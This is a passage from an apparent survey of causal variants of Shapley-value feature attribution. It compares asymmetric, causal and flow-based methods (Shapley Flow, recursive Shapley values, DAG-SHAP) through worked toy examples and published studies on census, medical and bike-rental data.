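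Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3% of accuracy. "Accuracy" here means the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Guessing in proportion to the class sizes would score about 64% on this measure, so the Shapley values of all the inputs add up to much less than 85%.

Frye and colleagues explain the increase by noting that sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. When those inputs can come first, they get credit for information that sex would also have provided. A network without a sex field could produce a similar number, so the 3% does not mean that this network relies on that field. One reviewer asked how one could know that such scores explain the model rather than the data. Frye and colleagues replied that the answer "lies somewhere in between",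 which seems right, since the score depends both on the network and on how sex is related to the other inputs in this population.

In their experiment with brain recordings, a network had to detect whether a patient was having a seizure from a one-second recording with 178 time steps. When earlier steps were ordered before later ones, the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten throughout.

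A reviewer wondered why an explanation should favour the start of a recording when signs of a seizure could appear anywhere. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure is either under way for the whole one-second recording or absent, and the early steps get the credit only because they come first. Frye and colleagues also trained a separate network for each time step, using only the data up to that step, and the networks' accuracies closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values. Researchers can thus check an asymmetric value by measuring how much accuracy an input adds to the inputs before it, though a reader may not want to know this.

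In medicine, the order can change which input appears most important. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. They measured predictions by the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly (chance is 0.5). Their best model scored 0.754 with the genetic inputs and 0.731 without them, which makes genes look almost irrelevant.

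But genes may also act through disease stage, so leaving them out while keeping the stage hides part of their contribution. Ordinary conditional Shapley values gave genes 0.130 of the C-index and disease stage 0.091. Asymmetric values that put genes before disease stage changed these to 0.173 and 0.062. Van de Wiel and colleagues chose asymmetric values partly because they did not know how age, sex and tumour site were related to the genes, and this method did not require them to specify it. They warn that the results have no causal interpretation without further assumptions.

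Restricting the orders can also make the calculation easier. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, consider data in which one variable influences all the others, which have no other links. Conditional Shapley values are intractable for such data even when the model is trivial. But the other inputs are independent once the common cause is known, so if it always comes first, exact asymmetric values for a decision tree take only polynomial time. An input also adds the same amount in any two orders that put the same inputs before it, so those orders can be grouped. In a larger test network, grouping reduced about 741 billion orders consistent with the causal graph to about 2,000 cases per input. The savings are smaller for large, densely connected graphs.

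### Causes that work jointly with their effects

Heskes and colleagues object that a causal arrow can change an asymmetric explanation even when it represents no actual influence. Their example is XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The inputs are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 1/2 and stays 1/2 when one input is known, until the second input determines it. When the output is 1, whichever input comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1/2, so the ordinary Shapley values are 1/4 each.

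Suppose we draw an arrow from X1 to X2 but give it zero strength. The model and the data are unchanged, but the distal weighting now allows only one order, so X1, the supposed root cause, loses all its credit and X2 gets 1/2. This is a counterexample to a remark by Frye and colleagues about their census experiment, that inputs placed first get at least as much credit as before.

Frye and colleagues advise users to include causal information only after an expert in the field has verified it, a responsibility they think users must accept in return for flexibility. An expert might well remove an arrow of zero strength, but a real, weak influence leads to almost the same result. Under the formulas of Heskes and colleagues, X1 gets no credit when both inputs are 0, however strongly it influences X2.

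The numerical chain has no such jump. If the temperature is on average a times the season, the distal credit is (4a, 6 − 4a), which approaches (0, 6) smoothly as a shrinks to zero. The jump occurs with XOR because neither input is informative without the other. Their joint contribution appears only when the second input is added, and the distal weighting gives all of it to the effect.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that putting the root cause first can defeat the purpose of looking for root causes. In one of their examples, X2 = X1 + 2Y, where X1 and Y are independent and equally variable, and the outcome is (X1 + X2)². This equals 4(X1 + Y)², so X1 and Y affect the outcome equally. Kelen and colleagues measure credit by how much of the variation in the outcome each input explains. When X1, the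 root cause, comes first, it gets a quarter of the credit and X2 gets three quarters.

They found similar effects in data on violent crime in 2,215 US communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.6% of the variation, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.2%. Together the two inputs explained 22.7%, more than the sum of 16.8%, although they are strongly correlated and might be expected to explain less than the sum. Whichever input comes second therefore gets at least 13%, well above what it explains alone.

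Their remedy is a model that adds up a separate function of each input and so cannot represent most joint effects. In such a model, the two inputs together explained 10.8% of the variation, and the second one got the small remainder that the distal weighting is meant to leave. The restriction also reduces accuracy, raising the unexplained variation from 38% to 41% for the full crime data and from 63% to 83% for air pollution in five Chinese cities. Because it means explaining a different model, it doesn't help somebody who has to account for the decisions of a model already in use. Kelen and colleagues still conclude that asymmetric values generally perform well, and recommend them where joint effects are absent.

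The XOR result is defensible as an account of events in time. After the first input, we know no more about the output than before, and the second input then determines it. But an engineer looking for the origin of a fault would want to know that both inputs were necessary.

Hidden common causes are another problem for asymmetric values. Obesity and sleep apnea, for example, might influence each other, or a genetic predisposition might cause both. Asymmetric values treat the two conditions as equals in either case and split the credit. Heskes and colleagues object that if genes cause both and the model uses only sleep apnea, obesity should get no credit, because changing it would not affect sleep apnea. Their own method combines the do-operator with either all feature orders or only those that put causes before effects.

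### Choosing between the two orders

The NeurIPS meta-review called the paper "very original and timely" but said it left open when to use the causal order and when to use the reverse. Reviewers had noticed that the paper uses both. In the census experiment, sex comes before occupation, but in a test for unfair discrimination in college admissions, an applicant's choice of department comes before gender. Frye and colleagues replied that the test has to reverse the causal order because it measures what gender adds once the department is known. This justifies the order for that test but gives no general rule for explaining why a model made a prediction.

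The distal order can also give surprising results when the outcome causes some of the inputs. *cc-Shapley* gives the example of a diabetes test taken after breakfast, where both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. Ordinary conditional values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain a high reading. If carbohydrates come before glucose in the order, they correctly get no credit.

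*cc-Shapley* compares two chains with an intermediate variable M. If X causes M and M causes the outcome, X gets credit. If the outcome causes M and M causes X, X gets none, even if X alone would be a good predictor. The paper calls this inconsistent. It may not matter to someone looking for causes, but someone choosing which symptoms to measure could discard a useful one.

Heskes and colleagues suggest using causal orders when events follow a clear sequence in time, and cite psychological theories in which people blame the root cause most in such cases. For the October and December days with nearly the same temperature, asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on the season. Heskes and colleagues found this too one-sided and preferred an explanation that also credited the temperature, but they left it to future user studies to test whether readers agree.

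## Sharing credit between cause and effect through total effects

Asymmetric Shapley values change the order in which inputs become known but keep the conditional rule for filling in the rest. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues instead give every order the same weight and fill in the unknown inputs with the values they would take if someone had set the known ones. An input then gets credit for its total effect, including its influence on the output through other inputs.

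### Setting values instead of learning them

The value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Because all orders count equally, all four of Shapley's axioms hold.

In the numerical chain, X2 is on average half of X1, the model is f = 2 x2, and the day's values are x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. There are four situations to evaluate:

| What somebody sets | Average temperature | v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
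| The season, to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The temperature, to 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |

The conditional rule gave the same four values of v, so averaging over the two orders again yields (1, 5), the evenly split pattern.

The two rules give the same result here only because the model doesn't use the season. When the temperature is 3, they lead to different expectations about the season, but this difference doesn't affect the prediction.

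The rules give different results if we reverse the arrow, so that X1 is ice-cream sales and depends on the temperature. Setting ice-cream sales to 2 leaves the average temperature at 0, so v is 0 instead of 2 when only X1 is set, and the attribution becomes (0, 6). The conditional rule would still give ice cream 1 unit.

### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also divide each contribution into two parts. Suppose somebody has already set the inputs in S and now sets input i. We can imagine this happening in two steps. First, the model receives the value x_i, while the remaining inputs, X_R, stay distributed as before. The resulting change in the average output is the direct effect. Then the remaining inputs respond to x_i, and any further change is the indirect effect:

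direct = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

indirect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

The two parts add up to v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), because the quantity they share cancels out. In the chain, they are:

| Order | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Temperature, direct | Temperature, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season first | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
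| Temperature first | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The season has no direct effect because the model does not use it, and the temperature has no indirect effect because it does not influence the season. Separating direct from indirect effects is useful because the season's total of 1 doesn't show whether the model uses the season field. The zero in the direct column shows that the season contributed nothing through the model's use of that field.

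However, the temperature's direct effect is 5, while its term in the formula is worth 6. When the season comes first, the expected temperature has already risen to 1, so learning that it is 3 adds less. The direct part of a causal value therefore depends on which inputs came earlier, and it isn't the same as the marginal value. Marginal values contain only direct effects, because under the marginal rule no input responds to any other.

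A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues liked the decomposition into direct and indirect parts, but noted that it is not obvious how to divide a total influence when there are many paths. With two inputs there is only one indirect path, but in a larger graph the indirect part is a single number that combines all the indirect paths.

### Four causal structures with identical correlations

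To compare the methods, Heskes and colleagues describe four worlds that would produce the same data. In each of them, both inputs average zero, X2 is on average a fixed multiple of X1, and the model reads only X2. The worlds differ in why the inputs are correlated. With the numbers of the running example, they look like this:

| Structure | X1 and X2 | Average X2 after do(X1 = 2) | v when only X1 is set |
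|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: X1 causes X2 | season and temperature | 1 | 2 |
| Fork: X2 causes X1 | temperature and season | 0 | 0 |
| Confounder: a hidden Z causes both | obesity and sleep apnea, with a genetic predisposition as Z | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle: each causes the other | obesity and sleep apnea | 1 | 2 |

The model predicts bike rentals in the chain, hotel occupancy in the fork and hours of sleep in the other two. In the cycle, Heskes and colleagues treat the data as the balance two variables reach by influencing each other. If somebody sets one, the other settles at a matching value.

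In all four worlds, the value function is 0 when no feature is set and 6 whenever X2 is set, so the attribution depends only on the value in the last column. If that value is 0, X1 adds nothing in either order and gets no credit. If it is 2, X1 adds 2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second.

The season, as the source of the chain, gets credit because changing it from winter to summer warms the air. When genes are a confounder that causes both obesity and apnea, obesity gets no credit, because losing weight does not change those genes.

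Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, lists the pattern that each method gives in each world. Bucur is one of the co-authors of the original paper. "Causes first" means that only orders in which known causes precede their effects count:

| Shapley values | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Conditional, all orders | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split |
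| Conditional, causes first | Root cause | Direct | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Causal, all orders | Evenly split | Direct | Direct | Evenly split |
| Causal, causes first | Root cause | Direct | Direct | Evenly split |

The first two rows are constant, so neither method's attributions depend on causal structure. Putting causes first helps the conditional rule in the chain and the fork, but not in the confounder or the cycle. Only the causal rule distinguishes those two. In the fork, the direct pattern also credits the root cause, because the season is both the source and the model's input.

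Causal values equal marginal values when hidden common causes produce every dependency, and they equal conditional values when every dependency is a mutual influence. Real correlations often have mixed origins, which the value function can also handle. Suppose X2 is on average 0.5 higher for each unit of X1, but X1 causes only 0.2 of this and a hidden factor accounts for the rest. Setting X1 to 2 then raises the average X2 to 0.4 and the average prediction to 0.8, so the attribution is (0.4, 5.6). As X1's causal influence shrinks to zero, its credit gradually does too, without the jump seen in asymmetric values in the XOR example.

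### When the model reads both inputs

So far, the model in the chain has ignored the source. In their supplement, Heskes and colleagues work out the case where the model uses both inputs, f = b1 x1 + b2 x2. Assume again that the averages are zero, with E[X2 | x1] = a x1 and E[X1 | x2] = g x2. The second equation gives the best guess of the season from the temperature, and it holds even though temperatures do not cause seasons.

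Setting X1 gives an average prediction of b1 x1 + a b2 x1, because X2 responds. Setting X2 gives only b2 x2, because X1 does not respond and keeps its average of zero. Averaging over the two orders gives the causal values:

φ(1) = b1 x1 + a b2 x1 / 2

φ(2) = b2 x2 − a b2 x1 / 2

The season gets full credit for its own term in the formula and half of what it contributes through the temperature. Under the conditional rule, learning X2 also changes the expected season, so the average prediction becomes b2 x2 + g b1 x2. The conditional values are

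φ(1) = b1 x1 + a b2 x1 / 2 − g b1 x2 / 2

φ(2) = b2 x2 − a b2 x1 / 2 + g b1 x2 / 2

The extra term, g b1 x2 / 2, is credit that passes backwards from the cause to its effect. In the decomposition it appears as an "indirect effect" of the temperature through the season, although the temperature does not influence the season.

For the model x1 + 2 x2, with a and g both 0.5, the prediction for our day is 8. Marginal values split it as (2, 6) and causal values as (3, 5). Conditional values split it as (2.25, 5.75), which gives 0.75 back to the temperature compared with the causal split.

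The difference is clearest when b2 is zero, because the model is then just x1, and the temperature neither enters the formula nor influences anything that does. The causal values are (2, 0), while the conditional values are (1.25, 0.75). The same inference from effect to cause made a 40-year-old in the US health survey seem young for her magnesium level. The causal rule would block that inference if the causal graph had an arrow from age to magnesium.

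### Bike rentals on two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues used the bike-share records from Washington, D.C., for their main illustration. They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, for 100 rounds on 80% of the days. Its seven inputs were the number of days since January 2011, a cosine and a sine for the time of year, the temperature, how warm it felt, the wind speed and the humidity.

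They specified only a partial causal order, with the long-term trend first, the two seasonal inputs second and the four weather inputs last. They assumed that the two seasonal inputs share a common cause, so setting one does not change the other. They had no better account of how the weather inputs were related, so they treated these inputs as influencing one another. To fill in unknown inputs, they assumed that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution.

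Marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal values attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to the season. For the October and December days at about 13 degrees, the marginal explanations were nearly the same, but the causal ones differed and included both season and temperature.

The numerical chain shows how this happens. The cool day from earlier has x1 = 2 and x2 = 0.5, and a mild day has the same temperature but x1 = −2. The prediction is 1 for both, but the expected temperature is 1 on the cool day and −1 on the mild day.

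| Shapley values | Cool for the season (x1 = 2) | Mild for the season (x1 = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Causal, all orders | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Causal, causes first | (2, −1) | (−2, 3) |

Causal values differ between the two days, but a reader might take the zero on the cool day to mean that the temperature did not matter. The value is zero because the temperature was above the yearly average but below the seasonal one, and these two effects cancel. The bottom row shows more clearly that the weather was disappointing, which is a reason to prefer the root-cause pattern for this kind of comparison.

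One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised a similar doubt. The reviewer argued that if the two days had the same temperature, the season should explain why their predictions differ, and asked why anyone should trust the method that gives the season the smaller effect. But the December prediction was slightly higher despite the worse season, so other inputs must have contributed. The reviewer was still right that the study doesn't establish which of the two explanations is better.

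Another reviewer objected that the comparison covers only two predictions and the credit given to only two inputs. The meta-review asked for more complex cases in which crediting only the root cause would be wrong.

Jullum and colleagues later repeated the study with their software package, *shapr*, and reported that their results agreed with the original. When they used only orders that put causes first, the season generally got more credit and the temperature almost none. Marginal and conditional values averaged over all orders gave the temperature more credit. However, they left out causal values averaged over all orders, the variant that Heskes and colleagues preferred for this example.

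### Other data and uses

Heskes and colleagues describe a second application in their supplement, using records from a large study of Alzheimer's disease. A small neural network distinguished healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's. The inputs were only weakly related to each other, and causal values were much like marginal ones. Putting causes first gave more emphasis to APOE4, a gene variant that affects the risk of the disease partly through amyloid, a protein that was also an input. So the choice of rule may matter little when dependencies are weak, even if the causal order is clear.

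*Causal Integrated Gradients* tests attribution methods on simulated data, where one can calculate exactly how much setting an input changes the outcome in a given case. For inputs with no causes of their own, causal Shapley values correlated with these effects almost as closely as the paper's own method did, and conditional values did much worse. But correlation ignores scale. In the numerical chain, the season's credit is always half of its effect on the prediction, and the correlation would still be perfect. The result supports using causal values to rank these inputs, but leaves open whether half is the right amount of credit.

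Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, applied the method to a neural network that controlled a robot arm as it moved a lever to a target angle. The network's eight inputs included three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever. Kernel SHAP, which computes marginal values, credited the distances more. Causal values generally moved credit to the joint angles, which help determine the distances. The researchers found this more intuitive because the network controls the joints, but they examined only three moments and did not ask other people whether they agreed.

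Their results also show a drawback of moving credit from effects to their causes. When the gripper closed on the lever, the lever's current angle got the lowest causal value overall, although the robot has to know where the lever is to grasp it. Remman and colleagues call this "curious" and suspect that the credit went to inputs earlier in the causal order, where they had placed the lever's angle last. The software also required them to include the target angle in the order, although it neither causes nor depends on any other input, and to let the joints influence the gripper.

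The *shapr* package can now compute all five variants in the table of patterns. The user states whether to restrict the orders, lists groups of inputs from causes to effects, and marks the groups in which a hidden factor produces the correlations. The package then draws the unknown inputs group by group, which can take much longer than ordinary conditional sampling. Bucur lists medical applications of causal values, including a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that compared three plausible causal orders.

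### How many steps someone recorded

The split is even only when the chain has two variables. Suppose the source is followed by k exact copies, each caused by the one before, and the model reads the last copy. For example, a sensor might pass its reading to a logger, which passes it to a database.

Setting any of these k + 1 variables fixes all the later ones, and therefore the prediction. So whichever variable comes first in an order gets all the credit. Each variable comes first in the same share of orders, so each gets 1/(k + 1) of the total. The source gets half the credit with one copy, a quarter with three and a tenth with nine.

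The source has the same influence in all these cases, which differ only in how many intermediate steps somebody chose to record. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, point out that one can always add such a step, because any influence travels by a signal that someone could inspect right after it leaves the source.

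They object to causal Shapley values even with a single copy, because the copy gets credit although, in their view, "only X1 should contribute". Their own measure credits each variable for the variation it adds to what it inherits. A copy adds none, so it gets no credit, and inserting it doesn't change the other contributions. This measure is close to the root-cause pattern, except that it divides the uncertainty of an outcome instead of a single prediction.

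Conditional values have a similar problem with duplicated columns, but causal values are less vulnerable to it. Suppose a second thermometer displays the temperature, but the model does not use that display. Setting the display changes neither the weather nor the prediction, so the display gets no causal credit and the season keeps its 1 unit of credit. The conditional rule would reduce the season's credit to 0.67. The season's causal credit falls to 0.67 only when the copy lies on the path from the season to the prediction.

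Other patterns of credit also pass this test. Marginal values give the source no credit, however many copies there are, while values that put causes first give it all of the credit. Kumar and colleagues note that an asymmetric explanation gives no credit to a redundant effect and leaves the other features' credit unchanged.

A user of causal values can partly avoid the problem by grouping the temperature with its copy as one input. *shapr* supports such groups, and the season then gets 1 unit again. The grouping is obvious for exact copies. For a longer chain of related but different measurements, the user has to decide which belong together, and the source's share depends on that decision.

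### The defence from possible scenarios

Heskes and colleagues defend the average over orders as a way of considering several scenarios. Somebody might set the season before the temperature, or the temperature before the season. They relate this to a theory they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, in which people judge causation by sampling possible scenarios. They also cite the idea in norm theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative.

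A NeurIPS reviewer who liked the references to psychology found this passage "entirely confusing" and asked why sampling scenarios should mean averaging over orders. Another asked why it makes sense to intervene on the known inputs. People usually leave inputs out to see how the model behaves without them, and this does not obviously require setting the rest.

The scenarios give a reason to mix the two orders, since both describe interventions that could have happened, but a weaker reason to weight them equally. In the example with copies, the weight on scenarios that begin with the source falls from a half to a tenth when the data set gains eight more copies. A person thinking about what might have happened is unlikely to consider the source less often because a technician had installed more loggers.

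*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* rejects the scenario that begins with the effect. It argues that if X2 has its value partly because of X1, forcing X2 to that value without X1 is "not a coherent intervention" for measuring what X2 contributed. The action itself is coherent, since a heater can warm a city in any season, but nobody heated Washington on the day in question. In this scenario the temperature gets credit for all 3 degrees, including the one due to the season.

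The paper supports its objection with an example in which X1 lies between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus a variation of its own between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two. When X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, the paper calculates attributions of 3/4 for X1 and 5/4 for X2, but argues that X1 should get more than X2 because X1 also acts through X2.

This example is less convincing than the general objection. The calculation starts from an output of 0, but once X1 is set, it uses the average of X2's own variation, 1/2, and credits that half unit to X1. If X2's own variation also starts from 0, averaging over both orders gives 1/2 to X1 and 3/2 to X2, and even putting the cause first gives only 1 to each. X1 contributed 1 and X2 added 1 of its own, so X1 should arguably get half of the credit in this example, but averaging over both orders gives it a quarter.

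## Placing credit on causal links instead of variables

The methods described so far give each variable one number, and the numbers must add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline, so any extra credit for the season reduces the credit for the temperature. Wang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by assigning credit to the links of the causal graph. Their method, Shapley Flow, can show that 2 units flow from the season into the temperature and 6 units flow from the temperature into the model, without assigning the 2 units to either variable.

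### How credit flows through the chain

To apply the method to the numerical chain, we draw the temperature's own variation as a separate noise node, U. The temperature is then exactly X2 = 0.5 X1 + U, where U averages zero and has no causes in the graph. On the day in question, x1 = 2 and U = 2, so x2 = 3 and the model f = 2 x2 predicts 6. Shapley Flow compares this day with a background case, where here every variable equals its average of 0.

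| Link | Credit |
|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | 2 |
| U → X2 | 4 |
| X2 → output | 6 |

Shapley Flow credits each link with the change in the model's output when the link starts to transmit, averaged over the orders in which links can start. Before that, the variable at the link's end receives the background value. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs change from 0 to 1. Switching off either link alone leaves the output at 1, so measuring credit that way would give neither link any. Averaging over the orders gives each link 1/2.

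It generates these orders by depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that follows one path to its end before trying the next:

1. Add a starting node with a link to every node that has no causes, and choose an order for the outgoing links of each node.
2. Follow the first link and update the node it leads to. Continue from there until the path reaches the output.
3. Credit the resulting change in the output to every link on that path.
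4. Go back to the most recent node with an untried link and continue from there.
5. When no links are left to try, repeat with other orders and average the results.

If the season goes first in the chain, the temperature rises from 0 to 1 and the output from 0 to 2, so each link on the season's path gets a credit of 2. The noise then raises the temperature to 3 and the output to 6, so each link on its path gets 4. The link from the temperature to the output lies on both paths, so it gets 6 in total. Starting with the noise gives the same totals because everything in the chain is linear.

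### Two cuts through one graph

Wang and colleagues define an explanation boundary as a cut that separates the nodes without causes from the output. Everything on the output's side of the cut counts as "the model", and the links that cross the cut are its inputs. The credits on these links always add up to the whole difference between the output and its background value.

We can cut the chain in two places. If we cut just before the output, the temperature's link carries all 6 units, which is the marginal answer, (0, 6). If we cut just after the season and the noise, their links carry 2 and 4. Counting the noise as part of the temperature then gives the root-cause answer, (2, 4). The two camps can agree on every link and still disagree about whether the model they are explaining includes the process by which summer warms the air.

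Neither cut gives the evenly split answer, (1, 5). Wang and colleagues can also represent conditional Shapley values as a cut, but only in a different graph, where every input has links to estimated versions of all the inputs. Some of those links represent inferences, such as guessing the season from the temperature, rather than causes.

Another axiom, boundary consistency, requires a link that crosses several cuts to have the same credit in each. Suppose the model is x1 + 2 x2 and predicts 8. The direct link from the season to the output now crosses both cuts and carries 2 units in each. The credits add up to 2 + 6 = 8 at the cut near the output and 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 at the cut near the sources. Without this axiom, drawing part of the system in more detail could change the credit of links further upstream, even though the system had not changed.

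Depth-first search guarantees boundary consistency because a node passes its new value along all its outgoing links before anything else changes, so the whole update counts as a single step upstream. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method with boundary consistency, linearity, efficiency at every cut and zero credit for links that never affect the output.

Putting credit on links also solves the problem of copied variables. Under causal Shapley values, the source's share falls to a quarter when three exact copies follow it. Wang and colleagues tested a chain of four identical variables, and Shapley Flow assigned the full effect to every link in the chain. Another copy would add a link with the same credit and leave the others unchanged.

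Links can also reveal influences that cancel out. Wang and colleagues used US census data to explain a 30-year-old's predicted income by comparison with a 39-year-old's. Marginal, conditional and asymmetric values all gave age almost no credit, but the links showed that age had opposite effects along different paths.

Wang and colleagues' health-survey example, where conditional values made age look protective, also shows that the choice of cut can leave a measured variable with no credit. Serum protein had a marginal value of −0.09 but an asymmetric value of 0, because the asymmetric method credited a root cause upstream of it, called "blood protein". That node was not in the data; they had added it to the graph to group two protein measurements.

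An explanation that credits links is harder to read than one that credits variables. For the health survey, the diagrams show only the ten strongest links. A reader who wants to rank the variables must also combine the links. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up each variable's outgoing links, but in the chain this gives 2 to the season and 6 to the temperature, which total 8 when the prediction is 6. Crediting links therefore avoids dividing credit between the season and the temperature only if nobody needs totals per variable that add up to the prediction.

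### A perfect score on linear tests

Wang and colleagues checked their method on linear models, where they could calculate the correct effects. They used the health survey and simulated data from a random graph with ten nodes. A variable's direct effect was its coefficient in the model times the change in its value. What they call its indirect effect was the change in the output if an intervention changed the variable, which is really its total effect. The table gives the average absolute error over 1,000 test cases and all variables:

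| Method | Direct, health survey | Direct, simulated | Total, health survey | Total, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shapley Flow made no errors on the census data either. But the test defines the right answers as the same quantities the method computes. In a linear system, the credit on the link from a variable to the output equals the variable's direct effect, and the credits on all its outgoing links sum to its total effect.

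The other methods could not have passed this test. In the chain, the direct effects are (0, 6) and the total effects are (2, 6), so a single pair of numbers cannot match both. The total effects also add up to 8, so no method whose credits must add up to 6 can match them. The test confirms that the software works and that links can hold both kinds of effect at once. Wang and colleagues reasonably call the test a "sanity check", and it gives no independent reason to prefer their method.

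### Dividing the credit from the top down

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) presents a related method, recursive Shapley values. The method first divides the change in the output among the variables without causes. It then divides each variable's share among its outgoing links by calculating how much credit the variable would have received if a given link had not passed on the change.

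In an example from Singal and colleagues, X1 and X2 both change from 0 to 1. X3 is five times X1, X4 and X5 are copies of X2, and the output is X1 + X3 + 2 X4 + 2 X5, which rises from 0 to 10. X1 gets 6 units of credit, 1 through its direct link and 5 through X3. X2 gets 4, 2 through each copy. Singal and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies four axioms: the flow into each variable equals the flow out, equivalent links get equal credit, redundant links get none, and linearity holds. This doesn't conflict with the uniqueness proof for Shapley Flow, which starts from different axioms.

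Recursive Shapley values are most useful when causes work jointly. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, consider an output X1 × X2, where X2 is a copy of X1. When X1 changes from 0 to 1, so does the output. Pearl's "natural direct effect" measures how much the output changes if the change in X1 passes only through the direct link, and his "natural indirect effect" measures how much it changes if the change passes only through X2. Each effect is zero because the product stays at zero until both factors change, so they account for none of the increase. Recursive Shapley values credit half of the increase to each path.

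The 2024 version allows for noise but averages over it. In the chain, it would explain the 2 units from the season but not the 4 from an unusually warm day. Singal and Michailidis also describe a version for individual cases, which keeps the noise at its actual value. Changing the season then raises the output from 4 to 6, so this version still explains only 2 units. To explain all 6, one would have to treat the noise as another source and let it change too.

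### Intervening on one link at a time

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* proposes DAG-SHAP, a method that calculates credit for causal links but outputs one number per variable. (A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a causal graph without loops.) *Causal Integrated Gradients* also attributes predictions along causal paths, but uses the model's gradients.

An ordinary intervention on the season changes it for everything that depends on it, while an edge intervention changes only the value passed along one link. For example, we could set the model's season input to summer while the weather depends on a season drawn at random.

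DAG-SHAP fixes the links at their actual values one by one. In a valid order, every link into a variable comes before the links out of it. The credit of link e is

Ψ(e) = average over valid orders of { E[f | do(links up to and including e)] − E[f | do(links before e)] }

and a variable's credit is the sum over its outgoing links.

In the chain, fixing the link from the season to the temperature raises the average temperature to 1 and the average prediction to 2. Fixing the link from the temperature to the output then raises the prediction to 6. The attribution to the two links is therefore (2, 4), the root-cause pattern. Shapley Flow gives the second link 6, but DAG-SHAP gives it 4 because it counts the inherited 2 units only once, on the link into the temperature. The credits on all the links therefore add up to 6.

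If the model and the causal relationships are linear, DAG-SHAP gives the same result as causal values that put causes first. The two can differ when inputs interact. If X1 causes X2, putting causes first requires all of X1 to come before X2. DAG-SHAP requires only that the link from X1 to X2 come before the link from X2 to the output, so the direct link from X1 to the output can come last. X1 can then get credit for its joint effect with X2.

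This reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem with XOR, where adding a link of zero strength from X1 to X2 changes the asymmetric attribution from (1/4, 1/4) to (0, 1/2). With the same link, DAG-SHAP shifts less credit and gives (1/6, 1/3), because the direct link from X1 comes last in only one of the three valid orders.

Shapley Flow with a noise node for X2 gives (1/4, 1/4) with or without that link, because X1 and the noise can change in either order. In the example of Kelen and colleagues, the root cause mattered as much as the other variable's own variation, but putting the root cause first gave it a quarter of the credit. A noise node would help there too, by giving half the credit to each.

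### The larger of two inputs

DAG-SHAP's main argument against intervening on whole variables relies on an example in which the output is the larger of X1 and X2, and X2 is X1 plus variation of its own. X1 and the own variation of X2 are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 2). The published calculation uses inconsistent baselines, so we redo it with the mean prediction as the baseline, as the method's definition requires.

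X2 is never smaller than X1 in the data, so the mean output is the mean of X2, which is 1. The output for this input is 2, which leaves 1 unit to divide between X1 and X2. Setting X1 to 1 raises the average output to 3/2. Setting X2 to 2 raises it to 2, whatever the value of X1. X1 therefore adds 1/2 when it is set first and nothing when it is set second, while X2 adds 1 when it is set first and 1/2 when it is set second. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/4 for X1 and 3/4 for X2.

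With edge interventions, there are three valid orders:

| Order of links | X1 → X2 | X1 → output | X2 → output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → output, X2 → output | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → output, X1 → output | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 → output, X1 → X2, X2 → output | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The 1/6 arises when the output receives X1 = 1 directly while X2 still varies freely. The larger of 1 and X2 then averages 7/6. The credits on the two links from X1 add up to 1/2 in every order, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

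Splitting the credit equally is reasonable here because X1 has the same distribution as X2's own variation, both equal 1 in this case, and the output is their sum. The paper's claim that X1 should get more credit than X2 doesn't follow once the baseline is consistent.

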